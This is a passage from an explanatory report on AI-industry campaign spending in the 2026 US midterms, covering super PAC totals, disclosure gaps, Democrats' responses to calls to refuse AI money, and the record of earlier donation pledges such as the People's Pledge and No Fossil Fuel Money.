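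The biggest Democratic beneficiaries after Bores include Wiener, who is supported by Abundant Future, a super PAC that received $4 million from AI donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina by mid-April. Leading the Future's affiliate spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, and $1.1 million each on Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ben McAdams in Utah and Ritchie Torres in New York.

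Mark Warner, the senator who called the data center moratorium "idiocy", received $164,705 from AI donors, the most in direct gifts of any Democratic candidate on White's list. But Ro Khanna, who has expressed support for a pause on data centers, also received $97,367, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, so some of his AI donors are presumably constituents. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, received $104,300, and his deputy, Katherine Clark, received $96,000.

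Ocasio-Cortez is not among the recipients White lists with more than about $105,000, so any money she received from the AI donors White tracks totaled no more than about that amount. ProPublica's *FEC Itemizer* lists the PACs that gave to her campaign in the 2024 cycle, including the Service Employees International Union's political fund, but that list leaves out gifts from individuals, including AI companies' staff.

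### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for AI money range from under $50 million to well over $200 million. The compilers include different donors and recipients, and some count money raised while others count money spent. The highest total below comes from *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), a list of 17 PACs by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses a narrower set of donors, "Big AI" companies and the people who run or fund them.

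| Compiler | Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | Over $237 million | June 12, 2026 | Money raised by 17 tech-funded PACs |
| Tech Influence Watch | Over $207 million | 2026 cycle, updated continually | All federal political gifts from AI donors, whatever the recipient |
| CNBC | Over $200 million | July 9, 2026 | What the two main networks say they have raised |
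| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | September 29, 2026 | Gifts from leading AI companies and individuals to super PACs and dark money groups |
| PaidForPolitics | $62.8 million | November 11, 2026 | The two networks' spending for and against candidates |
| Curi | $48 million | October 14, 2026 | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors |

By Curi's count, people who want stricter AI rules had spent $48 million by mid-October, more than Leading the Future's affiliates had spent by mid-November. This complicates the common view that the industry outspends its critics. Leading the Future has raised more than Public First, but the $48 million also includes money given through smaller groups and directly to campaigns.

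Tech Influence Watch is the most detailed tracker, but its total depends heavily on its definitions. White explains in *Colophon* that she includes companies if AI or cryptocurrency is a meaningful part of their business, and people who hold senior jobs at such companies or invest heavily in the field. She assigns a gift to a company if the company made it or the donor named the company as an employer. She counts all of these donors' federal political giving, including gifts unrelated to AI, so her $207 million total includes $23.8 million that went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC.

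The employer rule can mislead anyone who reads the company totals quickly. Tech Influence Watch's *Companies* attributes 25% of $199 million, or about $50 million, to OpenAI. The Brockmans gave $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., so nearly all of OpenAI's total is probably theirs. An OpenAI researcher's check to Bores would count toward the same total, even though Brockman's money opposed Bores. Donors' employer entries can also be out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in gifts listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

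White also describes Jobs and Democracy PAC as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", though it spent most of its money on Bores. She seems to classify it by its funders, since she calls Anthropic the network's main funder and notes that critics suspect the company wants rules that would help its business. PaidForPolitics classifies the PAC by its aims, under "stronger regulation".

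AI Money Watch tracks only Leading the Future, so it includes the millions spent against Bores but not the larger sum spent for him. In June it covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, according to Common Dreams. The top three beneficiaries then were Jackson, Bean and Torres, all Democrats. By November a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina had overtaken them with $2.3 million.

Another widely repeated figure is that AI companies and executives gave at least $83 million to federal campaigns in 2025. Barkan cited it in *AI's Bad Reputation Gives Democrats a Golden Opportunity*, a New York Magazine article that discussed Ocasio-Cortez's call. Barrientos's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* attributes the figure to FEC filings and data from the research group OpenSecrets but does not list the donors. The amount is plausible, since Leading the Future's super PAC reported $50.1 million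 for that year, and the Brockmans' $25 million for MAGA Inc., if they gave it in 2025, would bring the total to about $75 million. But most of this money went to super PACs rather than campaigns.

### What the filings leave out

The largest gap in the filings is the nonprofits' donors. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic was its only publicly known large donor. No donors behind Build American AI's $50 million have been publicly named. A third nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which has ties to two of Trump's advisers, said in March that it would spend at least $100 million. Barrientos reports that the Campaign Legal Center has filed complaints with the FEC alleging that AI super PACs used complex structures to hide their true funders. The FEC may never rule on the complaints.

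The federal totals also omit some advertising. Groups must report any advertisement that calls for a federal candidate's election or defeat, and any broadcast advertisement that mentions a candidate to the relevant voters shortly before an election. They generally don't have to report advertisements that praise a politician at other times. By April, Public First Action had run advertisements thanking three members of Congress for their records on AI. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that in May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and promoted them through Build American AI without disclosing the cost.

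The filings also show little about why donors give. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI safety law but spent about $8 million against Bores, a sponsor of the law, largely because he had wanted a tougher version. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, told Fortune (2026) that such efforts may have less to do with legislation than with making an example for other politicians. If so, the most important effect could be on candidates who see what happened to Bores and keep quiet about AI. The filings would not show this effect, because no committee would have to spend money on those candidates.

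Some donors on the other side had this fear. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to AI regulation after watching Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want politicians to feel that they "can't say anything" because a rich group would go after them. FEC records don't show donors' motives, so his donations are listed the same way as those of someone seeking a favor.

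It is even harder to establish whether the donors got anything in return. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's incoming administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. A favorable decision after a donation could reflect that influence, but the administration could also have already agreed with the donors. Experts interviewed by The Texas Tribune disagreed on the same question about Congress. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, said the money would "absolutely" influence decisions on AI. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups were choosing candidates who already shared their views.

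In 2025 Torres introduced an AI bill that critics called too friendly to the industry, and in 2026 Leading the Future's affiliate spent $1.1 million to help him keep his seat. The public filings can't show whether the group rewarded a legislator who already agreed with it or whether he expected that kind of help when he wrote the bill.

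## How politicians and donors responded

Justin Pearson, a Tennessee legislator, answered Ocasio-Cortez's post with "Yes!!!!!!!!" He had already become nationally known for fighting pollution from SpaceX's data centers, and his campaign's *Justin J. Pearson's Core Issues* calls for a pause on building the largest ones. His proposals on money in politics include overturning *Citizens United* and banning members of Congress from trading stocks, but they don't include a promise about whose donations he will accept. Ocasio-Cortez endorsed him in June, according to The Intercept's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Wades Into Tennessee Primary, Endorsing Justin J. Pearson* (2026).

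Pearson probably lost little by agreeing, because the AI industry was never likely to help him. The call was harder to accept for Democrats who already had the industry's support, and within three weeks a group of advocates asked five of them to give it up.

### The letter to five House Democrats

On April 15, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups, including Common Cause and Friends of the Earth, sent a letter asking five U.S. representatives to disavow the Leading the Future network and reject its recent endorsement of them. The five were Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

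The groups objected to the money because, they said, it came from "Donald Trump's biggest backers". They also objected to the network's support for preemption, the proposal that federal law should override state AI laws, which they said would "strip away safeguards for children, creators, and consumers". Their request was narrower than Ocasio-Cortez's because it covered only money from super PACs like Leading the Future and from tech executives allied with Trump, rather than all AI money.

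Liccardo, who represents the heart of Silicon Valley, was willing to accept Leading the Future's endorsement but not its money. The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out* reports that his staff learned of the endorsement from a journalist in early April, and that a staff member then texted the super PAC to tell it that the campaign did not want its financial support. After the letter, San José Spotlight asked Liccardo whether he would also reject the endorsement. He did not respond, and his office said only that it did not expect him to receive any money from the group.

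In June he told The Information that because Leading the Future was not spending in his race, "there's nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding.'" He thought millions of dollars from companies repelled voters and did little for AI's reputation. Turning the money down carried little political risk for him, since he holds one of the most Democratic seats in the country and had just won his primary easily.

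Liccardo does not object to smaller gifts from the industry. His PAC, Innovation for Good, takes up to $5,000 each from people at companies including Google, Oracle and OpenAI. He has also brought Democrats from competitive districts to Silicon Valley, where each could raise about $50,000 at an event with some 50 donors. His PAC and fundraisers had raised about $1.1 million for other candidates by June. Ocasio-Cortez would presumably count some of this as AI money. Liccardo answers that the sums are modest and anyone can look up where they came from. A candidate in a close race may still feel grateful for $50,000.

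Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez and Subramanyam do not seem to have answered the letter publicly. By mid-May, none of the five had publicly distanced themselves from the endorsement. Transformer wrote then that another Democrat, Val Hoyle of Oregon, would have been the first to do so. Gomez faced criticism from Angela Gonzales-Torres, a candidate for his seat. She signed the pledge against Leading the Future, and Bleeding the Future quotes her saying that any official who takes the network's money "has sided with those profiting off our pain and problems".

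Hoyle nearly disavowed an endorsement from Leading the Future, then backed away from doing so. The group endorsed her in May, along with Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). She first told Transformer that she was for innovation, "but not at the cost of people's well-being", and her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement. Shortly after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle sent a different statement, which her office then revised several times. In the last version, she said the group was building a broader coalition on AI regulation and that Democrats could not "put our heads in the sand and ignore the industry". Transformer does not report why she changed her position. Menendez's representatives did not respond to its questions, and Torres's spokesman did not answer specific questions about the endorsement.

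A few candidates refused support from AI PACs. Paul Kendrick, who was running for the Illinois House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want help from Making Our Tomorrow, a state PAC that Meta funds. Jack Schlossberg, who ran against Alex Bores in New York, advertised that he had accepted no AI PAC money. But his campaign had taken a donation from Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who also funds a PAC affiliated with Leading the Future. Schlossberg's claim could be accurate and still mislead voters who thought it covered donations from AI investors.

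### The Democratic Party's resolution

The Democratic National Committee discussed outside spending at its April meeting in New Orleans, and news reports differ on whether it criticized the AI industry. Jewish Insider's *DNC resolution criticizing AIPAC involvement in primaries voted down in committee* says members backed a measure that "called out" the AI and cryptocurrency industries. An Associated Press report published by the radio station WDBO describes a general condemnation of dark money and quotes the party's chair, Ken Martin, saying the DNC had passed "a blanket repudiation" instead of addressing industries and groups one by one.

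Each report accurately describes a different part of the text. Zayed Kadir, a member from New York, submitted the resolution, which is item 10 in the DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026* (2026). Its preamble names AI three times. It says that AI and cryptocurrency groups have poured money into Democratic primaries and misled voters with advertisements on unrelated issues, and that their unchecked influence endangers workers and consumers. The clauses that state the party's decision name neither industry. They condemn "the influence of unregulated dark money in Democratic primary elections" and urge candidates to be "vigilant about the source and intent of outside spending on their behalf".

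The DNC probably adopted this text with few or no changes. The Associated Press quotes the same condemnation of "unregulated dark money" from the version that passed, and Jewish Insider reports nearly the same title for it.

Taken literally, the condemnation of "dark money" does not cover most of the AI industry's reported spending, because Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors. The term better fits the nonprofits on the two sides, Build American AI and Public First Action.

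The resolution is not binding. It does not ask candidates to refuse or disavow anything, and it sets no penalty. The party cannot stop an outside group from buying advertisements. Larry Cohen, co-chair of Our Revolution, a progressive group that Sanders founded, wanted the party to "do something on this issue, not just say something". The DNC first attached a penalty to its position in November, when it adopted the debate rule for 2028.

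### From Sanders to Casar

Sanders's appeal is broader than Ocasio-Cortez's. Axios reports that he asks Democrats to refuse all super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. He has also introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act, which would spare candidates from having to disavow spending they cannot prevent. But AI executives could still donate their own money directly to candidates if super PACs were banned.

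Ro Khanna is co-sponsoring the House version. He wants every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 to promise that no super PAC will spend for them in the primary, and told the Associated Press that this should be "a litmus test". While defending Liccardo to San José Spotlight as independent and principled, he said, "I don't take a dime of PAC money", and argued that the broader problem was money in politics from any industry. The gifts he received from AI donors are consistent with that statement if they came from individuals, but a pledge against AI money would cover many of them.

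On May 27, Ocasio-Cortez launched the End Corruption Caucus with two other House Democrats, Jason Crow of Colorado and Mike Levin of California. In her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez, Crow, Levin Launch End Corruption Caucus* (2026), she promises to "remove dark money and special interests from our government". The three also introduced a resolution asking Congress to denounce corruption. The launch was an opportunity to turn her post into a formal pledge, but the announcement does not mention AI or ask caucus members to refuse any donations.

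Among politicians, Greg Casar of Texas did the most to build a campaign around the idea. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main organization of left-wing House Democrats. In August he urged his party to reject support from Leading the Future and predicted that the group would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today", Common Dreams reported. AIPAC, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, is a pro-Israel lobby whose heavy spending in Democratic primaries has made its support a liability with many of the party's activists.

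Casar's argument was mainly about winning elections. He said that Democrats who stood with the large majority of Americans who favor AI regulation should win over voters, "even if it means we don't win over all the money". He thus acknowledged that refusing AI money could leave Democrats with less funding, which Ocasio-Cortez did not do in her post.

On the day of that interview, Casar introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and use the revenue to create jobs for people who lose theirs. One of his two partners on the bill was Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whose primary opponent had attacked her for accepting Public First's help. Casar's work with her suggests that he objects less to AI money in general than to the people behind Leading the Future and what they want, a distinction absent from Ocasio-Cortez's wording.

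### The AI Pact and the Republicans

Another pledge, the AI Pact, appeared in August. It grew out of the Political Integrity Project, a group that opposes big money in politics and has a separate pledge for candidates. Candidates who sign the AI Pact make five policy promises, which include supporting mandatory safety reviews of AI models, a dividend for workers, and the right to sue over harm that AI causes. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centers. None of these promises restricts donations, so a candidate who signed only the AI Pact could accept the legal maximum from an AI executive.

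More than 15 candidates had signed by late August, among them Pearson and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska against the Republican Pete Ricketts. Earlier in the year, Public First's Republican super PAC had spent roughly $250,000 supporting Ricketts, according to Axios, even though its donors wanted stricter AI rules, which Osborn promised to fight for.

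No Republican had signed the pact by then, although its founders said they would welcome some. The clearest Republican attack on AI money came from Doug Fiefia of Utah. He campaigned against AI super PACs and the "tech oligarch" money behind them and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His campaign is evidence that attacking AI money can work in a Republican race, although attacking it is not the same as pledging to refuse it.

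The campaigners made it hard for other Republicans to join them. The April letter, for example, called Leading the Future's donors "Trump cronies". That may persuade a Democrat to give up an endorsement, but few Republicans would sign it. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by tech workers, took a more bipartisan approach. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group began campaigning in October against both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts.

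### The case for accepting help

The most common objection to refusing any large source of campaign money is that it puts one party at a disadvantage if the other keeps accepting it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made this argument at the time of the DNC's vote. "We just can't be handcuffing ourselves in the general to lose races," he told the Associated Press. He was talking about dark money from every source. He said restrictions would be fine on "an even playing field", but he was concerned about the general election, when Democrats face Republicans who have not promised to refuse the money.

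Khanna's proposal applies only to Democratic primaries, so he and Gallego disagree less than their language suggests. A primary-only pledge would also have covered most AI money in 2026, because the two main networks largely stayed out of contested general elections. For the same reason, Democrats who refused AI money would have given up very little in the general elections Gallego was worried about.

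The objection is stronger if refusing provokes the industry to fund the other side. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future was modeled on, helped defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio whom the crypto industry saw as an opponent. A pledge doesn't protect a candidate from such spending. Casar replies that the votes are worth more than the money, but that depends on how voters behave and could be wrong in any given district.

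Other Democrats accept the industry's support because they agree with some of what it wants. Liccardo's office told San José Spotlight that he supports federal rules on transparency, child safety and the risks of AI agents, and that Congress should override state laws only once such rules exist. His spokesperson called this better than "50 conflicting and disjointed state regulatory schemes". Liccardo announced in March, before Leading the Future endorsed him, that he was exploring a bill along these lines, so the endorsement cannot explain his position.

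Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, one of the groups behind the letter, replied that overriding state laws amounts to deregulation in the interests of the industry's wealthy backers. She may be right about the effects, but her argument is against Liccardo's policy and applies whether or not anyone funds him. A politician who sincerely favors federal rules can still refuse AI money, as Liccardo did, and doing so makes it easier to convince people that he is sincere.

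Hoyle's case is more troubling because her language moved closer to Leading the Future's while the group's affiliate was paying for advertisements supporting her. In 2025 she had called the White House's attempt to override state AI laws, which the group supported, a "Big Tech backroom deal". After the group endorsed her, she said the country needed "a broad federal framework based on common sense". She did not say that the framework should override state laws, so she had not necessarily reversed her position.

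The super PAC network Leading the Future rejects the charge that it opposes regulation. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads it, told Axios that its candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, wins the race against China and protects children. Hoyle, Menendez and Torres have all said that AI needs regulation, which gives his claim some support. The groups behind the April letter answered that voters want stronger guardrails and that the network's "political mission is to ensure that never happens". As of May, the network's nonprofit had praised the White House's framework, but the network had endorsed no particular bill in Congress, so it is hard to tell how strict the regulation Vlasto wants would be.

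Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told The Information that his network exists "solely to thwart Leading the Future." He said that Anthropic had no part in Public First's plans and contributed only after the network had raised $30 million. He told NOTUS that the aim was to reassure candidates who want to discuss AI policy: "You don't need to fear that the Death Star is gonna show up."

This is the disarmament argument applied to AI companies instead of political parties. Leading the Future was attacking Bores but never attacked Foushee or Ricketts, so the argument explains Public First's support for him better than its support for them. It also hasn't satisfied the opponents of the candidates Public First helps. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, accused him of accepting money from a different set of tech oligarchs, and Saikat Chakrabarti criticized Scott Wiener over the network's support for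 him in San Francisco. Liccardo thinks that even if OpenAI and Anthropic stay out of the super PACs' strategy, the size of the donations makes people believe the companies are trying to buy elections.

Some people in the industry agree. John O'Farrell is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is one of Leading the Future's main donors. He wrote in The New York Times in June that "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy" and predicted that the spending would intensify the backlash against AI.

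### Brockman stops giving

By the end of September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of the network's main donors, had also paused his giving. He told colleagues in an internal message that he and his wife Anna had given Leading the Future $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". The couple had earlier committed $50 million, according to The Information. The New York Times obtained the message, and *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Brockman's explanation that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

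Casar responded on September 30 that "the pressure is working". He credited progressives with making the network as toxic as AIPAC and again asked Democrats to reject AI billionaires' money.

Brockman's explanation supports part of that. He was worried about OpenAI's reputation, which the network could hardly have damaged without public criticism. The organizers of the ChatGPT boycott had deliberately linked OpenAI to the network, calling Leading the Future a super PAC that "ChatGPT & Palantir built". By June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had made statements distancing the company from the network, even though Lehane had helped create it.

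But Brockman wrote about "people here", and the pressure he described came at least partly from OpenAI's own staff. Some of them had donated to Bores while their president's money paid for attacks on him. They may have objected to the network's policies, its tactics, or having to answer questions about it. Casar and his allies may have added to their discomfort, but Brockman did not credit any politician or campaign in his message.

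Less flattering explanations are also possible. Leading the Future had beaten its main target in June, few contested races remained where it wanted to spend, and another $25 million would have arrived five weeks before the election. Brockman cited none of these, but they would have made stopping easier.

A month later, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the network as "flickering out". That was premature financially, since the network's nonprofit still had plenty of money.

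Ocasio-Cortez asked politicians to refuse AI money, but Brockman's decision did not depend on any candidate refusing it. She predicted that the money would be toxic to the politicians who took it. In this case it became a burden to the company whose president gave it. Brockman did not say he had changed his mind about AI policy, and the words "at this time" leave him free to give again before 2028.

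## What happened with earlier pledges

American candidates were refusing money from particular sources long before Ocasio-Cortez asked them to refuse the AI industry's. Many have pledged to refuse money from corporate PACs or fossil fuel companies, and more recently some have done the same with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby that Casar compares with Leading the Future. These pledges mostly cover money a candidate can return. The best-known attempt to stop outside advertising was a pact between two opponents in 2012.

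### The People's Pledge

In January 2012, Scott Brown, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed an agreement called the People's Pledge. Outside groups were already attacking both candidates. Crossroads GPS, associated with the Republican strategist Karl Rove, had linked Warren to the Occupy Wall Street protests, while the League of Conservation Voters had criticized Brown's environmental record, according to GBH (2012), a Boston public broadcaster.

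Blue Mass Group (2012), a Massachusetts political blog, published the pact's full text. If an outside group ran advertising that supported a candidate or attacked the opponent, the campaign that benefited had to give half the advertising's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. It had to pay within three days of learning the advertising's cost and sponsor. The pact covered television, radio and online advertising by party committees, super PACs and nonprofits, but not mail, phone calls or canvassing.

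The candidates could not order outside groups to stop spending, so they wrote to them jointly and warned that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help". When two groups ran advertisements for Brown several months before the election, he sent checks to charities Warren chose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. Neither candidate abandoned the agreement.

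In *A Plea for A Pledge*, Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, compared the race with that year's competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside groups accounted for 9% of all spending in Massachusetts and an average of 57% in the other three states. In Massachusetts, 36% of the television advertising was negative, compared with 84% in the other states. Dark money was also lower, at $3.3 million, compared with at least $13.6 million in each of the other states. But it still made up roughly 40% of the approximately $8 million that outside groups spent in Massachusetts.

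The pledge seems to have changed who paid for the campaign without making it cheaper. Brown and Warren together spent $82 million, which the Valley Advocate called a record for a Senate race, and outside money brought the total to about $90 million. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that outside groups in Virginia spent more than $52 million, or 62% of the total, which implies a total of about $84 million.

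The comparison covers only three other races, and Common Cause was urging more candidates to sign. The timing is better evidence of the pledge's effect. Outside groups were already advertising in January, and GBH reports that the attacks stopped abruptly when the candidates signed.

The penalty deterred groups by taking money from the candidate they wanted to help. If a super PAC spends $1 million on advertisements for Warren, her campaign loses $500,000, so she gains only if a dollar of the group's advertising is worth more to her than 50 cents of her campaign's own money. It may not be, because broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election and can charge outside groups much more. The campaign also controls what its own advertisements say.

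Because Brown also signed, Warren got relief from hostile advertising in return for giving up friendly advertising. A candidate who makes the same promise alone gets a much worse deal. If only Warren had signed, her allies would have had a reason to stop advertising, while Brown's allies could have kept attacking her at no cost to him. If she had promised only to denounce outside help, groups on both sides could have kept advertising at no cost to either campaign.

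*The DNC Chair Proposes Major Reforms to Limit Big Money* (Cohen, 2025) suggested that the DNC require some version of the People's Pledge in the 2028 presidential primaries. The debate rule the DNC adopted in November 2026 requires denunciations but not the payments that made the 2012 pact a deterrent.

Getting both candidates to sign is the hard part. *Outside money ban in Massachusetts Senate race is working* (Hartman and Moody, 2012) reports that Brown led the push for the 2012 agreement after going through a negative special election in 2010. By that July, consultants were already asking whether the ban had done electoral harm, and Brown lost in November.

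In his 2013 Senate race, Ed Markey, who would sign the pledge against Leading the Future in 2026, called for a People's Pledge. His Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, refused, and GBH (2013) observed that an earlier pledge might have cost Scott Brown, also a Republican, his seat. Outside groups then paid for a burst of negative ads in the race. Brown himself refused the pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire the next year, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*.

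Candidates in Rhode Island's Democratic primary for governor signed a pledge in 2014, and others proposed one in Senate races in Alaska and Kentucky. But as often as not, the proposal was a way to attack an opponent, according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014). A candidate who expects more outside help than her opponent has little reason to sign, so the opponent can propose a pledge, expect her to refuse, and campaign on the refusal.

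### Refusing corporate PAC money

The promise to refuse corporate PAC money needs no agreement from an opponent, and it spread much faster. Among the House Democrats' top recruits, 6% made the promise in 2016 and 72% did in 2018, according to Roll Call's *How the ‘No Corporate PAC’ Pledge Caught Fire* (2018). The main organizer was End Citizens United, a liberal PAC that wants stricter campaign finance laws. Nicholas Jenkins, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, counted 52 members of the Congress that took office in January 2019 who had made the promise. Every major Democratic presidential candidate in the 2020 race made it too, according to Campaign Legal Center's *No PAC Money Pledges Are in*.

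By May 2026, 204 candidates had joined End Citizens United's newer program, which combines the promise with support for ending dark money and banning stock trading by members of Congress, according to the group's *Memo* (2026).

The pledge spread quickly partly because it cost candidates little. PACs of all kinds supplied about $900,000, or 4.59%, of the nearly $19.7 million Kamala Harris had raised as a senator, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Democratic candidates begin to steer away from corporate donors*. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, called the pledge "a smart political move" because candidates weren't giving up much. Challengers gave up even less, since corporate PACs rarely support anyone running against an incumbent. The candidates who signed in 2018 did not plan to reject help from super PACs.

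Signers find the promise harder to keep once they are in office. Colorado's Jason Crow, who later helped Ocasio-Cortez found the End Corruption Caucus, told Roll Call that at least two lobbyists had asked whether he would go back on his pledge once elected.

In NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026), House Democrats who refuse corporate PAC money say that they or their staff spend 10 to 20 hours a week calling potential donors. One member said anonymously that they chose between committee meetings and donor meetings. Delia Ramirez of Illinois said she goes to fewer community events because she needs money in reserve in case AIPAC, AI or cryptocurrency groups fund a primary opponent.

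Emily Randall of Washington refused corporate PAC money in her first campaign for Congress but began accepting it immediately after she won in 2024. She holds a safe seat, and said her job was now to raise as much as possible for colleagues in close races. House Democrats pay dues to their party's campaign committee, and one member, speaking anonymously, said it was "really hard" to pay them in full without corporate money.

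Ocasio-Cortez told NOTUS that women, people of color and people from poorer backgrounds often don't know many people with thousands of dollars to give. But she can refuse corporate money more easily than most of her colleagues. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets told WhoWhatWhy that whether politicians refuse it depends less on ideology than on their "relative fame", because famous politicians can raise millions from individuals. Pramila Jayapal, one of the first to refuse corporate PAC money, makes about two hours of fundraising calls a month. A first-term member in a swing district would give up much more by refusing AI money than Ocasio-Cortez would.

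Pledgers recover much of the lost money from other donors. The political scientist Michelangelo Landgrave told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that small donations often make up 70% to 80% of the shortfall. A study of Democratic candidates in 2018, listed in the research index ScienceGate, found that pledgers received less from business PACs but more from individuals, including individuals with ties to business. A company's executives can thus partly replace its PAC as donors, which is a good reason for a pledge against AI money to explicitly cover executives.

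Corporate money also reaches candidates who pledged to refuse it through other politicians' committees. Cait Conley, who refused corporate PAC money in a close House race in New York, got nearly half of her federal PAC money from committees that accept it, according to Kalra. Democratic leadership PACs gave candidates $24 million in the 2026 cycle through June 30, up from nearly $19 million at the same point four years earlier. Only part of that money came from companies.

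Defenders of the pledge say this money buys less influence. Michael Beckel of the nonprofit Issue One told Kalra that a company loses the benefits of a direct donation when the money passes through someone else's PAC. He has a point, since Conley would know which party leader had helped her but might not know which defense company had helped the leader. The Institute for Free Speech's *Pledges Against Corporate PACs Do Little but Confuse and Harm* objects that the pledge makes candidates appear to sacrifice more than they do. That is also true, especially when they still have old donations to spend.

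Jasmine Crockett, a Texas congresswoman, swore off corporate PAC money for her 2026 Senate campaign. She had taken more than $315,000 from corporate PACs since 2023 and had transferred funds from her House campaign to her Senate campaign. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets told The Intercept (2026) that her promise relied on a "technicality". A pledge against AI money that took effect on signing, as the No Big Tech Money pledge does, would also not cover money taken earlier.

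### The No Fossil Fuel Money pledge

Two environmental groups launched the No Fossil Fuel Money pledge in 2017 by carrying a large copy around the California Democratic Party's convention and daring candidates to sign it in front of 300 activists. About 2,000 candidates at all levels of government had signed it by the 2018 elections. No Fossil Fuel Money's *History of the Pledge* reports that all the Democratic presidential candidates signed before the 2020 primaries ended, and that the pledge had more than 5,400 signers going into the 2026 election cycle.

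The No Fossil Fuel Money campaign publishes a "Wall of Shame" of people it removed for breaking the pledge or withdrawing from it. Its page *Who's broken the pledge?* lists 23 names, less than 0.5% of all signers. They include Representatives Troy Carter of Louisiana, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez of Washington, whom the campaign accuses of taking thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in oil money.

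That failure rate probably makes the pledge look more effective than it was. Most of the 5,000 signers are not in Congress, and oil companies may never have offered many of them anything. A fairer rate would count only signers who were offered fossil fuel donations, but nobody seems to have calculated it. Eight of the 23 names are listed for taking money from Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility. Those cases suggest that a pledge is hardest to keep where a single donor dominates local politics.

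Beto O'Rourke's record shows why a pledge's wording matters. The former Texas congressman drew criticism for signing the pledge and then taking large sums from people who worked in the oil industry, as The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke signed this pledge on oil money. Did he break it?* reports. The pledge covers executives, lobbyists and PACs, so whether he broke it depended on the donors' jobs. In May 2019, after weeks of pressure during his presidential campaign, he announced that he had signed, according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke signs "No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge" after weeks of pressure* (2019). He followed the pledge in the national Democratic primary, where activists were watching, but the pledge campaign says he chose to resume taking the money when he ran for governor of Texas, an oil state.

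Joe Biden also signed the No Fossil Fuel Money pledge in 2019. Members of the coalition behind it soon accused him of using loopholes to accept money from the fossil fuel industry and its lobbyists, according to Friends of the Earth Action's *No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition Members Call Out Biden's Questionable Fundraising Practices*.

The Democratic Party had more trouble keeping its own pledge than most signers did. In June 2018, the DNC banned donations from fossil fuel companies' PACs, then reversed the ban in August. Reformers got the restriction into the party's platform in 2020, but the party quietly dropped it, according to *DNC Chair Moves to Confront Corporate and Dark Money in 2028 Primaries* (Moore, 2025). A party has to raise money for candidates in oil states as well as in New York, so a pledge may suit a candidate's district but not her party.

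### AIPAC

For decades AIPAC lobbied Congress without endorsing candidates or giving them money. It set up a PAC in 2021 and then a super PAC, United Democracy Project. The super PAC spent $26 million in its first election cycle, $37.9 million in 2024 and about $62 million by August 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026). In 2024 the super PAC helped defeat Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman and critic of Israel.

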